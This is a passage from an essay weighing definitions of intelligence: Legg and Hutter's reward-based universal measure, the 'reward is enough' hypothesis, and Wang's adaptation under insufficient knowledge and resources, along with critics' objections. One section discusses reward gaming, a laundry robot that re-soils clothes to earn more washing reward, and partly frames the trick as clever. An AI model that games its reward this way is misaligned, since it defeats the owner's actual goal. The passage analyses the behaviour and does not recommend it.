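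If the lengths are swapped, so that A takes 5 bits and C takes 2, the generalist still scores 0.244 but the specialist drops to 0.106, even though neither agent has changed. With these rewards, the specialist scores higher whenever A has more weight than B and C combined.

The full measure includes infinitely many environments, but Legg and Hutter point out that the ones with short descriptions contribute by far the most to the total. An agent that is good at a few very simple tasks could therefore outrank one that is fairly good at a great many complicated ones. Deep Blue scores badly partly because the rules of chess take many bits to describe. An equally narrow machine could score much better if its one game had very short rules.

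The length of a description depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of bits, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a constant of *c* bits can change the weight by a factor of up to 2^*c*. The three bits added to A in the example divide its weight by eight, and a constant of 1,000 bits would allow a factor of about 10^301. The constant matters least for very long descriptions, but environments that need them hardly affect the score.

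Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggest using only simple machines, though they say nobody has yet found an elegant way to identify the simplest one. They expect the choice of machine to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, which can deal with many kinds of environment.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that any computable agent gets nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score on the machine it is designed for, but nearly the lowest on some others. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

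A simplified example shows how this can happen. On one possible reference machine, the one-bit program "0" describes an environment with two buttons. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it presses the left button first, and otherwise it never gets any reward. Every other program begins with ten 1s. The button environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. An agent that can only press the left button scores at least 0.5, while an agent that happens to press the right button first scores less than 0.001, however quickly it learns afterwards.

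Even though nobody would choose this machine in good faith, the definition has to include a rule about which machines are acceptable in order to exclude it. Legg and Hutter rejected discounting because it left one number unspecified, but their definition also leaves the reference machine unspecified, and that choice affects the weight of every environment. The formula looks simpler than it is because the choice appears only in the meaning of *K*.

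### Are simple environments more likely?

Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject this justification. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that simple and complex things exist together, since elementary particles make up galaxies and people make up firms and nations. There are good arguments for simplicity in machine learning, but in their account these concern the amount of computation needed and reliable prediction, not whether the truth is simple.

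This is a strong objection if the weights are probabilities, as Legg and Hutter say. But they also argue from how people judge intelligence. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8, the expected answer is 10. As with Harman's two formulas, a more complicated rule can fit the same numbers, and Legg and Hutter give one that continues with 58. Test designers mark 58 as wrong, and most people would agree. If preferring simple patterns is part of what we mean by intelligence, a measure should on average reward agents for doing so, whatever the real world is like. This is a reason to give simple environments more weight, but not to halve the weight with every bit, and a rule that reduces it more slowly might suit the generalist better.

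Decision theorists also have rules that use no weights. Dominitz and Manski describe two for choosing an action when one doesn't know which situation one is in. The maximin rule picks the action with the best worst case. The minimax-regret rule compares each action with the best one available in each situation, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

One can apply both rules to the three environments, though neither is meant to measure intelligence. The generalist wins under maximin because its worst result is 0.6 and the specialist's is 0.2. The two tie under minimax regret because each falls short of the other by at most 0.4, the generalist in A and the specialist in B and C. Changing the description lengths would not affect either result.

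These rules would not work for Legg and Hutter's full set of environments, because both would leave all agents tied. Some computable environments give no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent has a worst case of zero. And for any agent, some environments give the full reward only for a long series of actions that this agent is very unlikely to perform, so the largest possible regret is always about 1.

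Including every computable environment avoids having to choose among them, but it makes weights necessary. Anyone who wants to avoid weights must use a smaller set and explain what belongs in it. Dominitz and Manski consider that task central to intelligence. For them, an intelligent decision maker can specify a realistic range of possibilities, without ruling out too much or taking every remote possibility seriously. They concede that this moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "realistic".

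### Reward as an explanation of abilities

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a different kind of claim. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities arise because they help an agent get reward. One of their examples is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. Although this reward is simple, getting it in a forest requires a wide range of abilities, including recognising and handling good nuts, choosing and remembering hiding places, and misleading animals that might steal the nuts.

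The choice of reward may not matter much. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go with a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, without being rewarded specifically for either.

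This is a hypothesis about what produces abilities, and it would be false if, for example, agents that maximise reward in rich environments never learned a language. But if intelligence is defined as reward maximisation, it is trivially true that maximising reward is enough for intelligence, and no experiment with squirrels or programs could confirm or refute that claim.

The hypothesis could still support the definition indirectly. If it is true, a definition that mentions only reward might cover much the same systems as the Columbia Encyclopedia's list of nine abilities, which would make it both simple and close to ordinary usage.

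But that would depend on the environment. When the coins in Legg and Hutter's game are fair, an agent that always guesses one head can expect as much reward as any other agent, without any of the squirrel's abilities. A reward-based definition therefore also needs a condition on environments. Legg and Hutter require success in many of them. Silver and colleagues think a single environment is enough for general intelligence if it is as rich as the natural world, where an animal has to forage, fight and flee, but they would need to explain how rich an environment has to be.

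Both versions assume that a single number can represent any goal. Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, calls this the reward hypothesis, which the paper distinguishes from its own hypothesis. Peter Vamplew and colleagues disputed the assumption in a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argued that a single number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence in animals and machines, and that researchers should keep different objectives separate. Chen's case of hunger and tiredness, which comes from this debate, illustrates the disagreement. Silver and colleagues hold that one reward signal can combine several objectives by weighting them.

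Sometimes no set of weights will do. Suppose an animal can spend its day in one of three ways:

| Day | Food | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 10 | 0 |
| Sleeping | 0 | 10 |
| Some of each | 4 | 4 |

If food has weight *w* and rest has weight 1 − *w*, the mixed day always scores 4. The better of the other two days always scores at least 5, because their scores, 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*), add up to 10. So no choice of *w* makes the mixed day score highest, even though an animal that needs both food and rest to survive should choose it.

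A different rule solves the problem. If the day's score is the amount of food or the amount of rest, whichever is smaller, the mixed day gets 4 and the others get 0. This score is also a single number, so the example doesn't refute the reward hypothesis. But the rule is more complicated than adding two amounts, and applying it during the day requires keeping track of how much the animal has already eaten and slept. More needs would complicate the rule further. The definition remains short because it leaves the scoring and record-keeping to the environment.

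### Greed and luck

Chen rejects the reward-based definition, despite its simplicity, because it does poorly on similarity and fruitfulness. He mainly has Silver and colleagues' version in mind. He discusses Legg and Hutter's definition in his treatment of adaptation instead, so he doesn't check whether their formula already answers his objections.

He first objects that the definition favours greed. If researchers count the reward at each step, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward will seem the most intelligent, although people usually think it more intelligent to wait for a better one.

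Legg and Hutter's formula counts the expected total reward, so it can favor patience, as one of their own examples shows. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest or climb, and if it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle. In cycle *k*, resting gives a reward of 2^(−*k*−4), climbing gives none, and sliding gives 2^(−*k*). An agent that rests forever gets a total of 1/16. One that climbs in the first cycle, slides in the second and keeps alternating gets 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. The patient agent gets more than five times as much, so the measure ranks it higher.

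This objection therefore fails against the formula. Chen does recommend looking at each step, because frequent results are better evidence of skill. Investors have more confidence in an adviser who makes steady gains than in one with large gains and losses, even if the second is sometimes ahead. But this is advice about how to test an agent. A researcher can define intelligence by the total and still record what happens at each step.

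Chen's second objection is that counting only the total reward gives credit for luck. A child who ends up with more marshmallows may have foreseen getting more, or may have wanted to eat at once and gotten more by mistake.

Legg and Hutter discuss another case, in which a man lays twenty 10-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. After a few rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But the man intends to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive by what Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck". They still want a measure that favours the sensible player.

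If saying yes in round 13 is fatal in one environment, saying no is fatal in another whose description is about as long, so the two roughly cancel out when we average over environments. That leaves the simpler game without any shooting, which has more weight and in which saying yes is better. Similarly, a child who waits by mistake may do well in one experiment but will not in most others.

So the formula also answers Chen's objection about luck, at least as a definition. In practice, researchers can test an agent in only a limited number of environments, and a lucky agent might do well in all of them. The average also can't remove the luck of the specialist, whose one strength happened to match the environment with the shortest description.

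### Dark rooms and gamed rewards

Chen's next objection concerns rewards that arise inside the agent. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things act to minimise surprise, and one could treat the absence of surprise as a reward. The surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an event that is certain to happen has zero surprise. In a dark, silent room, the same thing is certain to happen at every moment. It is unclear why an animal that minimises surprise would ever leave such a room, and it would seem odd to call the animal intelligent for staying there until it starved.

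This is a good objection to using the absence of surprise as the only reward, and Silver and colleagues also doubt that minimising surprise is enough for general intelligence. It is a weaker objection to defining intelligence by reward in general, because an animal rewarded by food has good reason to leave the room. So does an animal that enjoys learning, and Sutton proposes elsewhere that learning is rewarding in itself.

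Chen replies, in effect, that every reward has its own dark room, because an agent that discovers a very rewarding state will try to stay in it. But staying isn't always unintelligent, as when someone keeps a job she loves for thirty years. The behaviour seems stupid only when the reward no longer matches the goal it was supposed to represent.

Chen gives the example of a laundry robot that gets a reward for washing dirty clothes. Once everything is clean, it makes the clothes dirty again so it can keep washing them. Chen thinks this disregard for everything except the reward conflicts with the ordinary concept of intelligence.

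The robot isn't obviously unintelligent. People often call a swindler or a tax dodger clever, although both defeat the purpose of the rules. If parents paid their child for each plate she cleaned and she started dirtying plates on purpose, they would probably be annoyed and a little impressed. The robot's trick shows some grasp of how its reward works, and much of the fault lies with whoever chose the reward.

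Even so, the definition loses something here, because McCarthy spoke of achieving goals, and people usually distinguish a goal from the measure used to score it. The owner's goal is to have clean clothes, but the reward counts washes. Legg and Hutter's formula measures only reward, so the robot gets the highest score even if its strategy leaves the owner with nothing to wear. By Sutton's test, too, the robot's goal is to wash, because expecting it to maximise washes predicts its behaviour far better than expecting it to aim at clean clothes.

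Legg and Hutter consider a more extreme case, in which an agent has complete control over its own reward. The perfect agent would give itself the maximum all the time, and the measure would become meaningless. They compare this to people taking drugs. They also admit that a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that sets the reward based on the state of the environment. They combine the goal system with the environment because two parts are enough for their purposes. The two-part version is simpler, but only the three-part version lets one ask whether the goal system rewards the right thing.

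### Comparing people with machines

Chen's last objection is that reward makes it hard to compare people fairly with machines. Two stock traders can compare their profits, and two programs can compare their scores if they have the same reward. But suppose a person and a program both play a puzzle game. The program's designers built it to get the highest score, while the person may care more about enjoying the game and give up some points to do so. A lower score wouldn't necessarily mean she is less intelligent.

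The alternative is to compare the rewards that a person and a program each experience or record internally. A programmer can read off a program's total reward at any moment, but nobody can do this for a person. Even if we could measure her enjoyment, we would still need to know how many of the program's points it was equal to.

Legg and Hutter avoid the second difficulty by using only rewards that come from the environment, so they face the first. Their formula applies to anything that can receive signals and respond to them, including a person at a keyboard. They suspect that people might not score very highly. The human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and someone facing streams of unfamiliar symbols might do worse than some learning programs. A low score could also mean that the person was bored or had not understood which symbols stood for reward. Legg and Hutter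 mention a similar problem in research on animals, where it is hard to separate solving a task from finding out what the task is.

Chen considers a compromise in which researchers assume that every test-taker, human or machine, is trying to get the reward. This makes the comparison possible, but he thinks it turns the definition into a special case of problem solving. He also still regards greed and foresight as unsolved problems for it. Expected totals mostly solve those two problems, so the compromise is more attractive than he allows. Intelligence testers already make the same assumption when they compare schoolchildren, some of whom are not trying. They can encourage such a child or test her again on another day.

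Researchers could pay adults a fixed amount for every point. This would make a person's reward more like the program's, but not identical, because a dollar means less to someone who is rich or would rather be somewhere else.

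## What does an adaptation-based definition gain and lose by being simple?

Psychologists linked intelligence to adaptation long before anyone needed a definition that also covered machines. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test with Théodore Simon in 1905, thought intelligence rested on good judgment, which for him included the ability to adapt to circumstances. In the 1920s Rudolf Pintner defined intelligence as the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations. Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, called intelligence "the most highly developed form of mental adaptation" (quoted by Wang).

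These definitions could be short partly because they were about people. Wang points out that psychologists use the concept of intelligence mainly to study how people differ, so they can leave out whatever people have in common. Everyone has limited memory and limited time to think, and meets problems they don't know how to solve. A program that sorts names always has a procedure to follow and enough time to finish it. A definition that covers both people and programs therefore has to state conditions that Pintner could take for granted.

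### Wang's definition, clause by clause

Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources." What counts as insufficient depends on the problem. A system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has time to run that procedure. A doctor in an emergency department often lacks both, unlike the sorting program.

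Wang says that a system in this position has to be finite, work in real time and be open to new tasks:

- **Finite:** its speed and memory stay roughly constant over any period. Every real system is finite, so this may seem trivial, but Wang means that the system has to manage its capacity and not merely use it up. The doctor has to decide which patient to think about first.
- **Real-time:** new tasks can arrive at any moment, even when the system is busy, and each has to be done within a limited time. A correct diagnosis can be worthless if it comes too late.
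- **Open:** nothing restricts what the tasks are about, as long as they come in a form the system can take in. The doctor may see a disease she has never heard of, or a test result that contradicts what she believed, and she still has to respond sensibly.

Time pressure can make a less reliable answer the better choice. Suppose the value of a diagnosis halves every ten minutes. After ten minutes the doctor has a 60% chance of being right, and after twenty minutes, with a blood test, she has a 90% chance. The quick diagnosis is worth 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 on average, and the careful one 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225. If the value fell by only a tenth every ten minutes, the careful diagnosis would be worth more, at 0.729 compared with 0.54.

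Wang doesn't require knowledge and time to be insufficient for every task. The doctor treats many simple cuts for which she has enough of both, but Wang thinks such tasks don't really call for intelligence. Someone might object that if the doctor solves a problem, she must have had enough knowledge to solve it. Wang answers that her knowledge was insufficient when she started.

In Wang's sense, a system adapts when it tries to use past experience to predict what will happen and limited resources to meet unlimited demands, whether or not it succeeds. If a treatment has helped 18 of the last 20 patients with certain symptoms, a doctor who starts to prescribe it is adapting. The treatment may harm the next patient, who has a new strain of the disease, but the doctor's decision was still adaptive because her experience supported it. Nothing can guarantee that the future will resemble the past,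 since the system's future is unrestricted.

An adaptation-based definition deals with luck more directly than a reward-based one does. Legg and Hutter's formula has to average over many environments before lucky and unlucky results cancel out. By Wang's definition, two doctors who learned the same lesson from the same cases have adapted equally well, even if one of them then has an unlucky week. The disadvantage is that an observer can't judge how well a system adapts from its results alone, but also has to know what the system has experienced and how it used that experience.

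Wang also requires adaptation to happen within the lifetime of a single system and to depend on that system's experience. This excludes evolution, in which changes arise independently of experience and are kept only if they help. When a population of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic, for example, it is usually because the resistant ones survived and multiplied, not because any bacterium learned to resist.

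Wang says the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. He doesn't say that intelligent systems always perform better. Intelligence works better than a fixed ability only when the environment changes, but slowly enough for past experience to still be useful. If diseases and treatments never changed, a printed table of treatments might serve a hospital better than a doctor who learns from her cases, and if they changed completely every hour, neither would help.

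### What the short sentence leaves out

The computer scientist Peter Stone says in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020) that readers need the two and a half pages of explanation that follow Wang's definition to understand it. The phrase "adapt to its environment" doesn't by itself imply anything about beliefs, actions or tasks, and the meaning of "insufficient knowledge and resources" becomes clear only later. Stone counts this against the definition's exactness.

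It also counts against its simplicity. With Wang's main conditions included, the definition might read as follows:

> Intelligence is the capacity of an information-processing system to change its behaviour during its lifetime in ways that its past experience supports, whether or not the changes succeed. The system must do this with limited speed and memory, when new tasks on any subject can arrive at any time, with limited time for each.

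This longer version has 56 words, and Wang's sentence has 20. Word counts depend on vocabulary, but the longer version also adds several clauses to everything in plain adaptation. So the gap in simplicity between Wang's concept and plain adaptation is larger than his sentence suggests.

Some of the clauses are closely connected, which makes the concept easier to grasp than a list of the same length. For example, a system open to an unrestricted future can't guarantee success, so it makes sense to judge the attempt. A system that always had sufficient knowledge and resources also wouldn't need to adapt.

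The lifetime condition is different, because it doesn't follow from the others. A species also faces an uncertain future with limited resources, and it adapts by evolving. Someone who read only Wang's sentence could reasonably conclude that evolution is intelligent.

### Bacteria, tardigrades and migrating birds

This gap matters when Chen argues that an adaptation-based definition covers too much. He cites Gignac and Szodorai, who say the capacity to adapt to the environment may be "excessively broad" because many kinds of factors can lead to adaptation. But they approve of Wang's phrase "insufficient knowledge" because it suggests that the system is dealing with something new.

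Chen's first examples are bacteria and other microorganisms, which adapt but which people don't usually call intelligent. He then gives examples to answer a possible reply, that intelligence requires success at a variety of meaningful tasks in diverse environments: viruses that infect several species, tardigrades (microscopic animals that survive freezing and high pressure) and jumping spiders that use different movements to catch different prey. He also uses Gignac and Szodorai's example of migrating birds, whose successful adaptation is partly instinctive.

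Wang's conditions deal with most of these cases:

| Example | Source of the ability | Plain adaptation | Wang's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that become resistant | Selection over generations | Included | Excluded |
| Virus that infects several species | Selection over generations | Included | Excluded |
| Tardigrade that survives freezing | Inherited response | Included | Excluded |
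| Spider with a movement for each kind of prey | Inherited, learned or both | Included | Depends on what it learned |
| Bird that follows an inherited direction | Inherited response | Included | Excluded |

If the spider inherited all its movements, it is only choosing from a fixed set, though the movements may look clever. If it tries a movement, fails and uses a different one next time, it is learning from experience, and so it is slightly intelligent by Wang's definition. That seems right, because someone who watched a spider learn this way would have some reason to call it intelligent.

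Migrating birds can also rely on either instinct or experience. Suppose a storm blows a flock far to the east. A young bird that keeps flying in its inherited direction shows only instinct. An older bird that remembers earlier journeys and corrects its course is using its own experience. A definition based only on adaptation doesn't distinguish between them, since migration helps both survive.

Chen quotes Wang's definition and mentions that it refers to effort more than outcome, but his examples are mostly objections to the plain version. They show that "adaptation" is too simple on its own, but not that Wang's fuller concept is too broad.

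The human immune system is a more difficult example for Wang. It changes within one person's lifetime, has limited resources, has to respond quickly and can deal with infections it has never met, yet hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Wang could answer that it works rather like evolution, because the body produces immune cells with a huge variety of receptors before it meets an infection, and the cells that happen to match then multiply. But the system as a whole responds differently the second time it meets an infection because of the first. Whether Wang's definition excludes the immune system depends on whether one looks at the separate cells or at the whole system, and his sentence doesn't settle that.

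Chen also objects that an adaptation-based definition emphasizes reacting to the present environment too much and planning for the future too little. This is a fair objection to a definition based only on how well a system fits its current surroundings. But Wang's explanation of adaptation includes using the past to predict the future. A squirrel that learned from one hungry winter to store more nuts would be adapting to the next winter before it came.

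Chen also complains that successful adaptation is a result of intelligence, not its definition, and that defining intelligence this way doesn't explain why people count the ability to reason about abstract concepts as intelligence. Wang avoids part of this complaint because he doesn't define intelligence by success. But it is still odd to say that someone working on a problem in pure mathematics is adapting to her environment. Most of Wang's definition fits her well, since her knowledge and time are insufficient and she learns from her failed attempts. The rest fits only if "environment" includes mathematical problems, which makes the word less exact.

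### Experts who know enough and geniuses who can't cope

Crosby and Shevlin worry, by contrast, that Wang's definition leaves out some intelligent systems. They agree with him that survival alone isn't enough for intelligence, since nematode worms and some shellfish thrive on very simple strategies in stable surroundings. But they describe two kinds of system that they think his definition might miss.

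A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge, and so many ways to solve each problem, that it never runs short of either. Crosby and Shevlin's example is the honeybee's navigation. Bees use landmarks, the sun's position and the polarisation of light, which helps on cloudy days, and they also track how fast and in which direction they have flown. If one method fails, another usually works, so a navigating bee rarely lacks the resources it needs. Yet Crosby and Shevlin regard its abilities as a sign of intelligence.

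Wang could say that navigation is only one task, and that the bee's knowledge and resources are insufficient for its life as a whole. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this reply. They think an expert could have plentiful knowledge and resources in every area of its life and still be intelligent.

The strength of this objection depends on how the expert acquired its knowledge. If it learned, it must have had the capacity to adapt at the time, and it may still have that capacity even though it no longer needs it. Wang defines intelligence as a capacity, so he can call such an expert intelligent. If it never learned and contained every answer from the start, it would resemble a machine that only looks up its replies in an impossibly large table. Most people would agree with Wang that such a machine is not intelligent. The objection is strongest for cases in between, such as an animal that inherited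 a rich and flexible set of skills.

A "Fragile Genius" does something difficult extremely well but copes badly with uncertainty elsewhere. Crosby and Shevlin imagine a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself, or even obtain paper for his music. They add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, because without our culture and technology we would struggle to find food, build a shelter or treat an injury.

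The composer has to work with insufficient knowledge and resources in his music too. No known procedure produces a great symphony, and he can't try every possibility. A sequence of 20 notes, each chosen from the 12 in an octave, can be written in 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, ways. Trying them all at a million a second would take over 100 million years. A composer who learns from his earlier pieces which sequences are worth trying is adapting in Wang's sense.

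So the definition doesn't exclude the composer, but it may rank him below an ordinary person who can cope with a wider range of new tasks, and many people would rank them the other way round. The same problem arises for the specialist and the generalist under Legg and Hutter's measure. Its environment weights decide that ranking, but Wang gives no weights, so his definition doesn't settle how the composer and the ordinary person compare.

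### A system that has stopped learning

A trained computer system is a more common example of an expert that doesn't adapt. Wang says that in much of machine learning, a learning algorithm produces a model from data, and people then use the model as a fixed procedure for solving problems. The training is a form of learning, but the finished model gives the same response to the same input however often it fails. Because its ability is fixed, the model is not intelligent by Wang's definition, even if it outperforms every human expert.

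Some researchers accept this result as a starting point. *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) takes it as an axiom that a system that cannot learn is not intelligent. The paper connects this with people's habit of no longer calling a computer intelligent once it has solved a problem. Looking back, they find that the developers solved the problem, because the machine never acquired the relevant knowledge itself.

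That explanation suits a program whose designers wrote every rule, but it suits a trained model less well, because the model did get its abilities from data. A brain injury could leave the emergency doctor unable to form lasting memories but still able to diagnose familiar diseases as well as before. She could take a patient's new symptom into account for the rest of the conversation, but she would forget it by the next morning. Most people would say that she had lost something important but was still intelligent.

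A language model with fixed parameters is a similar case. Its later replies can depend on what someone told it earlier in the conversation, although nothing changes permanently. It adapts to some extent if the conversation counts as its lifetime, but not if its lifetime is the whole period in which people use it. Wang speaks of "the lifetime of a single system", but doesn't say how long a change has to last.

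### Could one repair meet both complaints?

Bees and migrating birds show why it is hard for a definition of intelligence to satisfy everyone. Both navigate partly by inherited abilities. Crosby and Shevlin count the bee's navigation as a reason to call the bee intelligent, while Gignac and Szodorai use the bird's migration to show that successful adaptation needn't involve intelligence. A definition can agree with both judgments only if it identifies a relevant difference between the two animals.

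Crosby and Shevlin suggest giving the complexity of tasks, and the ability to solve them, a more prominent role. They don't propose an exact wording, and the wording affects which systems count as intelligent. If a system must both adapt and solve complex tasks, the definition becomes narrower and still excludes a Resilient Expert that doesn't adapt. If either is enough, the definition includes the expert, but also a conventional program that performs very complicated calculations. Giving each some weight could put the bee above the bird, but it adds at least one free parameter and requires someone to decide how complex each task is.

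*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) does more to include experts. It defines intelligence as the limited capacity of an adaptive system to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness. This structure may be "learned or evolved", so the bee's inherited skills can count. The definition excludes a large random table because storing a lot of information is not enough. But an inherited sense of direction helps a bird choose better actions, so the complaint about migration applies to this definition too.

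Another possible repair is to include past learning. In 1921 the psychologist Stephen Colvin held that people are intelligent insofar as they have learned, or can learn, to adjust to their environment. The words "have learned" would cover experts who acquired their knowledge and systems that have finished training, and the definition would still exclude tardigrades. It would not cover the bee's inherited skills. It would also treat identical systems differently. Suppose one machine learns a skill and stops learning, and an engineer then builds an exact copy of it. The two would behave the same way from then on, but only the first would have learned anything.

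The computer scientist Kristinn Thórisson mainly addresses the complaint that the definition is too broad. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), he calls Wang's definition the most important one proposed to date but thinks that "adaptation" needs qualifying, since sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket and species adapt by evolving. The words "information-processing system" in Wang's definition already exclude the sand, though. Thórisson proposes defining intelligence as discretionarily constrained adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources.

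By this he means that the agent, or someone else, can freely add constraints on how it adapts. One can ask a person to do the dishes without breaking them, or to finish before noon. People also set constraints for themselves, as when a teacher decides to grade assignments before noon so she can write in the afternoon. Thórisson argues that evolution can't do this, because uniform physical laws determine its course and nobody can give it arbitrary goals.

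This seems too strong, because breeders do give evolution goals. A dog breeder can aim for shorter legs and require that the dogs still be able to hunt. Wang's lifetime condition excludes breeding more clearly, since no single dog's legs get shorter through experience. Thórisson's amendment does account for people's ability to pursue almost any goal under almost any restriction, which Wang's sentence omits. But it might exclude animals that learn well but can't take instructions, and it doesn't help with Resilient Experts.

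Thórisson also thinks that long working definitions are often better than short ones for complicated subjects, because a definition that is too simple can leave out something essential and mislead researchers. For example, if psychologists defined cognitive development as the difference between a person's abilities at two points in time, they might collect test scores and neglect the process of growth. His own amendment adds only two words, but he needs several paragraphs to explain them.

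Stone accepts Wang's definition as "a" definition of AI but not as "the" definition. He prefers a broader one from a 2016 report he wrote with colleagues, which describes AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act. This leaves room for researchers with different aims, and Stone worries that a narrow definition will dictate what counts as AI. But the report's definition is of a field of research, not of intelligence itself. A university could use it to decide which projects belong in its AI department, but not to judge whether a bee is more intelligent than a tardigrade.

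Wang responded to the commentaries in 2020 but didn't adopt the proposed changes in his later wording. His 2022 version, which Gignac and Szodorai quote, differs from the one his commentators discussed only in small ways, such as using "ability" instead of "capacity" and "working" instead of "operating". It contains neither Thórisson's constraint nor a requirement to succeed at complex tasks.

Wang words the definition differently in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, where intelligence is "the experience-driven form of adaptation" and the ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources. The small addition of "experience-driven" would exclude most of Chen's examples without further explanation. The mention of achieving goals partly gives Crosby and Shevlin what they want, but it fits awkwardly with Wang's view that adaptation is the attempt and not the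 success. Neither change would make an expert that inherited all its skills count as intelligent, and Wang probably wouldn't want that, since he regards a fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence.

### Testing adaptation, and adding beliefs and desires

Chen's main complaint about adaptation, apart from its breadth, is that it is hard to test. A history teacher may adapt quickly to new questions about history but slowly to new questions about physics. An overall score would have to combine her results in every environment, and nobody can test her in all of them.

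*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that any definition based on learning or adapting comes with a clear measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. This works well for a single task that is equally new to everyone. But someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how to combine the speeds, so Chen's difficulty remains. Measuring speed also rewards success, which Wang's definition doesn't require.

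A fixed set of test questions is also a poor measure of how well a computer can learn. Wang thinks such a test can indirectly measure how well people learn, because they start life with similar abilities, so those who can solve more problems have probably learned better. But designers can give a computer almost any abilities from the start, so what it can do now is little evidence of what it could learn.

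Wang's book offers a more modest method, comparing systems instead of measuring each one separately. A system is more intelligent than an otherwise equal one if it adapts faster, accepts more forms of information, or uses its resources more efficiently. If a system is comparable with *n* others and more intelligent than *m* of them, its degree of intelligence is *m*/*n*. A system that is more intelligent than three of four others scores 0.75. If researchers add six weaker systems, its score rises to 0.9, nine out of ten, although it hasn't changed.

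Some pairs of systems can't be compared in this way, since one might adapt faster while the other accepts more forms of information. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) accepts that a property can allow some comparisons without allowing measurement. That is enough for Wang's purposes, but not for Chen, who wants to compare any person with any machine.

Because the definition is so simple, Chen thinks it might be worth giving up a little simplicity to make it less broad. He suggests counting only successful adaptations that are based on an individual's beliefs and desires. A tardigrade can survive freezing, but presumably not because of anything it believes about the cold, so it would no longer count as intelligent. The condition also connects adaptation with the mind, which brings the definition closer to ordinary usage.

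But Chen rejects his own repair, because it makes the definition less exact and harder to test. Researchers would first have to decide which animals and machines have beliefs and desires. It is unclear whether a migrating bird wants to reach the south or only follows an impulse to fly. Similarly, one can describe a chess program as wanting to win or as following instructions. Wang warned against defining intelligence through vague words about the mind, and "belief" and "desire" are such words.

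Chen doesn't consider the simpler repair of adding Wang's own conditions about lifetime and experience. These conditions exclude the tardigrade without any claim about its mind, and researchers can at least partly test them. They could give two similar animals, or two copies of a program, different experiences and then set both the same problem. If the experiences make no difference to how they respond, the animals or programs have shown only a fixed ability. If the experiences do make a difference, the researchers still have to judge whether each response makes sense given what that individual experienced, but this takes much less judgment than deciding what a bird believes.

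## When is an extra condition worth the added complexity?

A new condition always makes a definition less simple, so it should correct more wrong classifications than it causes and add less complexity than other repairs would. Wang's conditions about lifetime and experience take only a clause or two to state, and they stop resistant bacteria and frozen tardigrades from counting as intelligent, which is more than most conditions achieve for so little complexity.

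### Limited resources

Wang's definition adds the condition of "insufficient knowledge and resources" to plain adaptation. Legg and Hutter call the part about resources "either superfluous, or wrong." If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, they argue, every agent has them and a definition needn't mention them. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful way of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

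The first half of this argument treats "limited" and "insufficient" as the same. Wang separates them when he compares his definition with the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which is about making good decisions with limited information and time. A finite system can have enough resources for everything it does if, like a pocket calculator, it only accepts tasks it can manage. So the condition excludes some systems that a requirement of finiteness alone would allow.

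The second half of Wang's definition excludes only machines with unlimited computing power. Making a computer a trillion times faster lets it try every combination of a lock with only twelve more digits in the same time. If people can set it problems of any size, it will still run short of computing power, so it can count as intelligent. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI never runs short because it has infinite computing power, but nobody can build it.

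Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. They say we would not think the rat more intelligent just because its brain was much smaller. This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by efficiency, and so to the rule in Wang's online book that the more efficient of two otherwise equal systems is the more intelligent. The objection doesn't apply to his definition as worded, which only requires that resources run short, as they would for both the rat and the person.

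### Exhaustive search

Wang replies by appealing to ordinary usage. As far as he knows, all intelligence tests have a time limit, stated or not, and people don't usually call it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best.

Two people each want to open a door with a four-digit code. One starts at 0000 and works upwards, which could take 10,000 attempts. The other notices that four of the keys are worn and tries only the 24 codes that use each of them once. Both eventually get in, but only the second has done anything clever.

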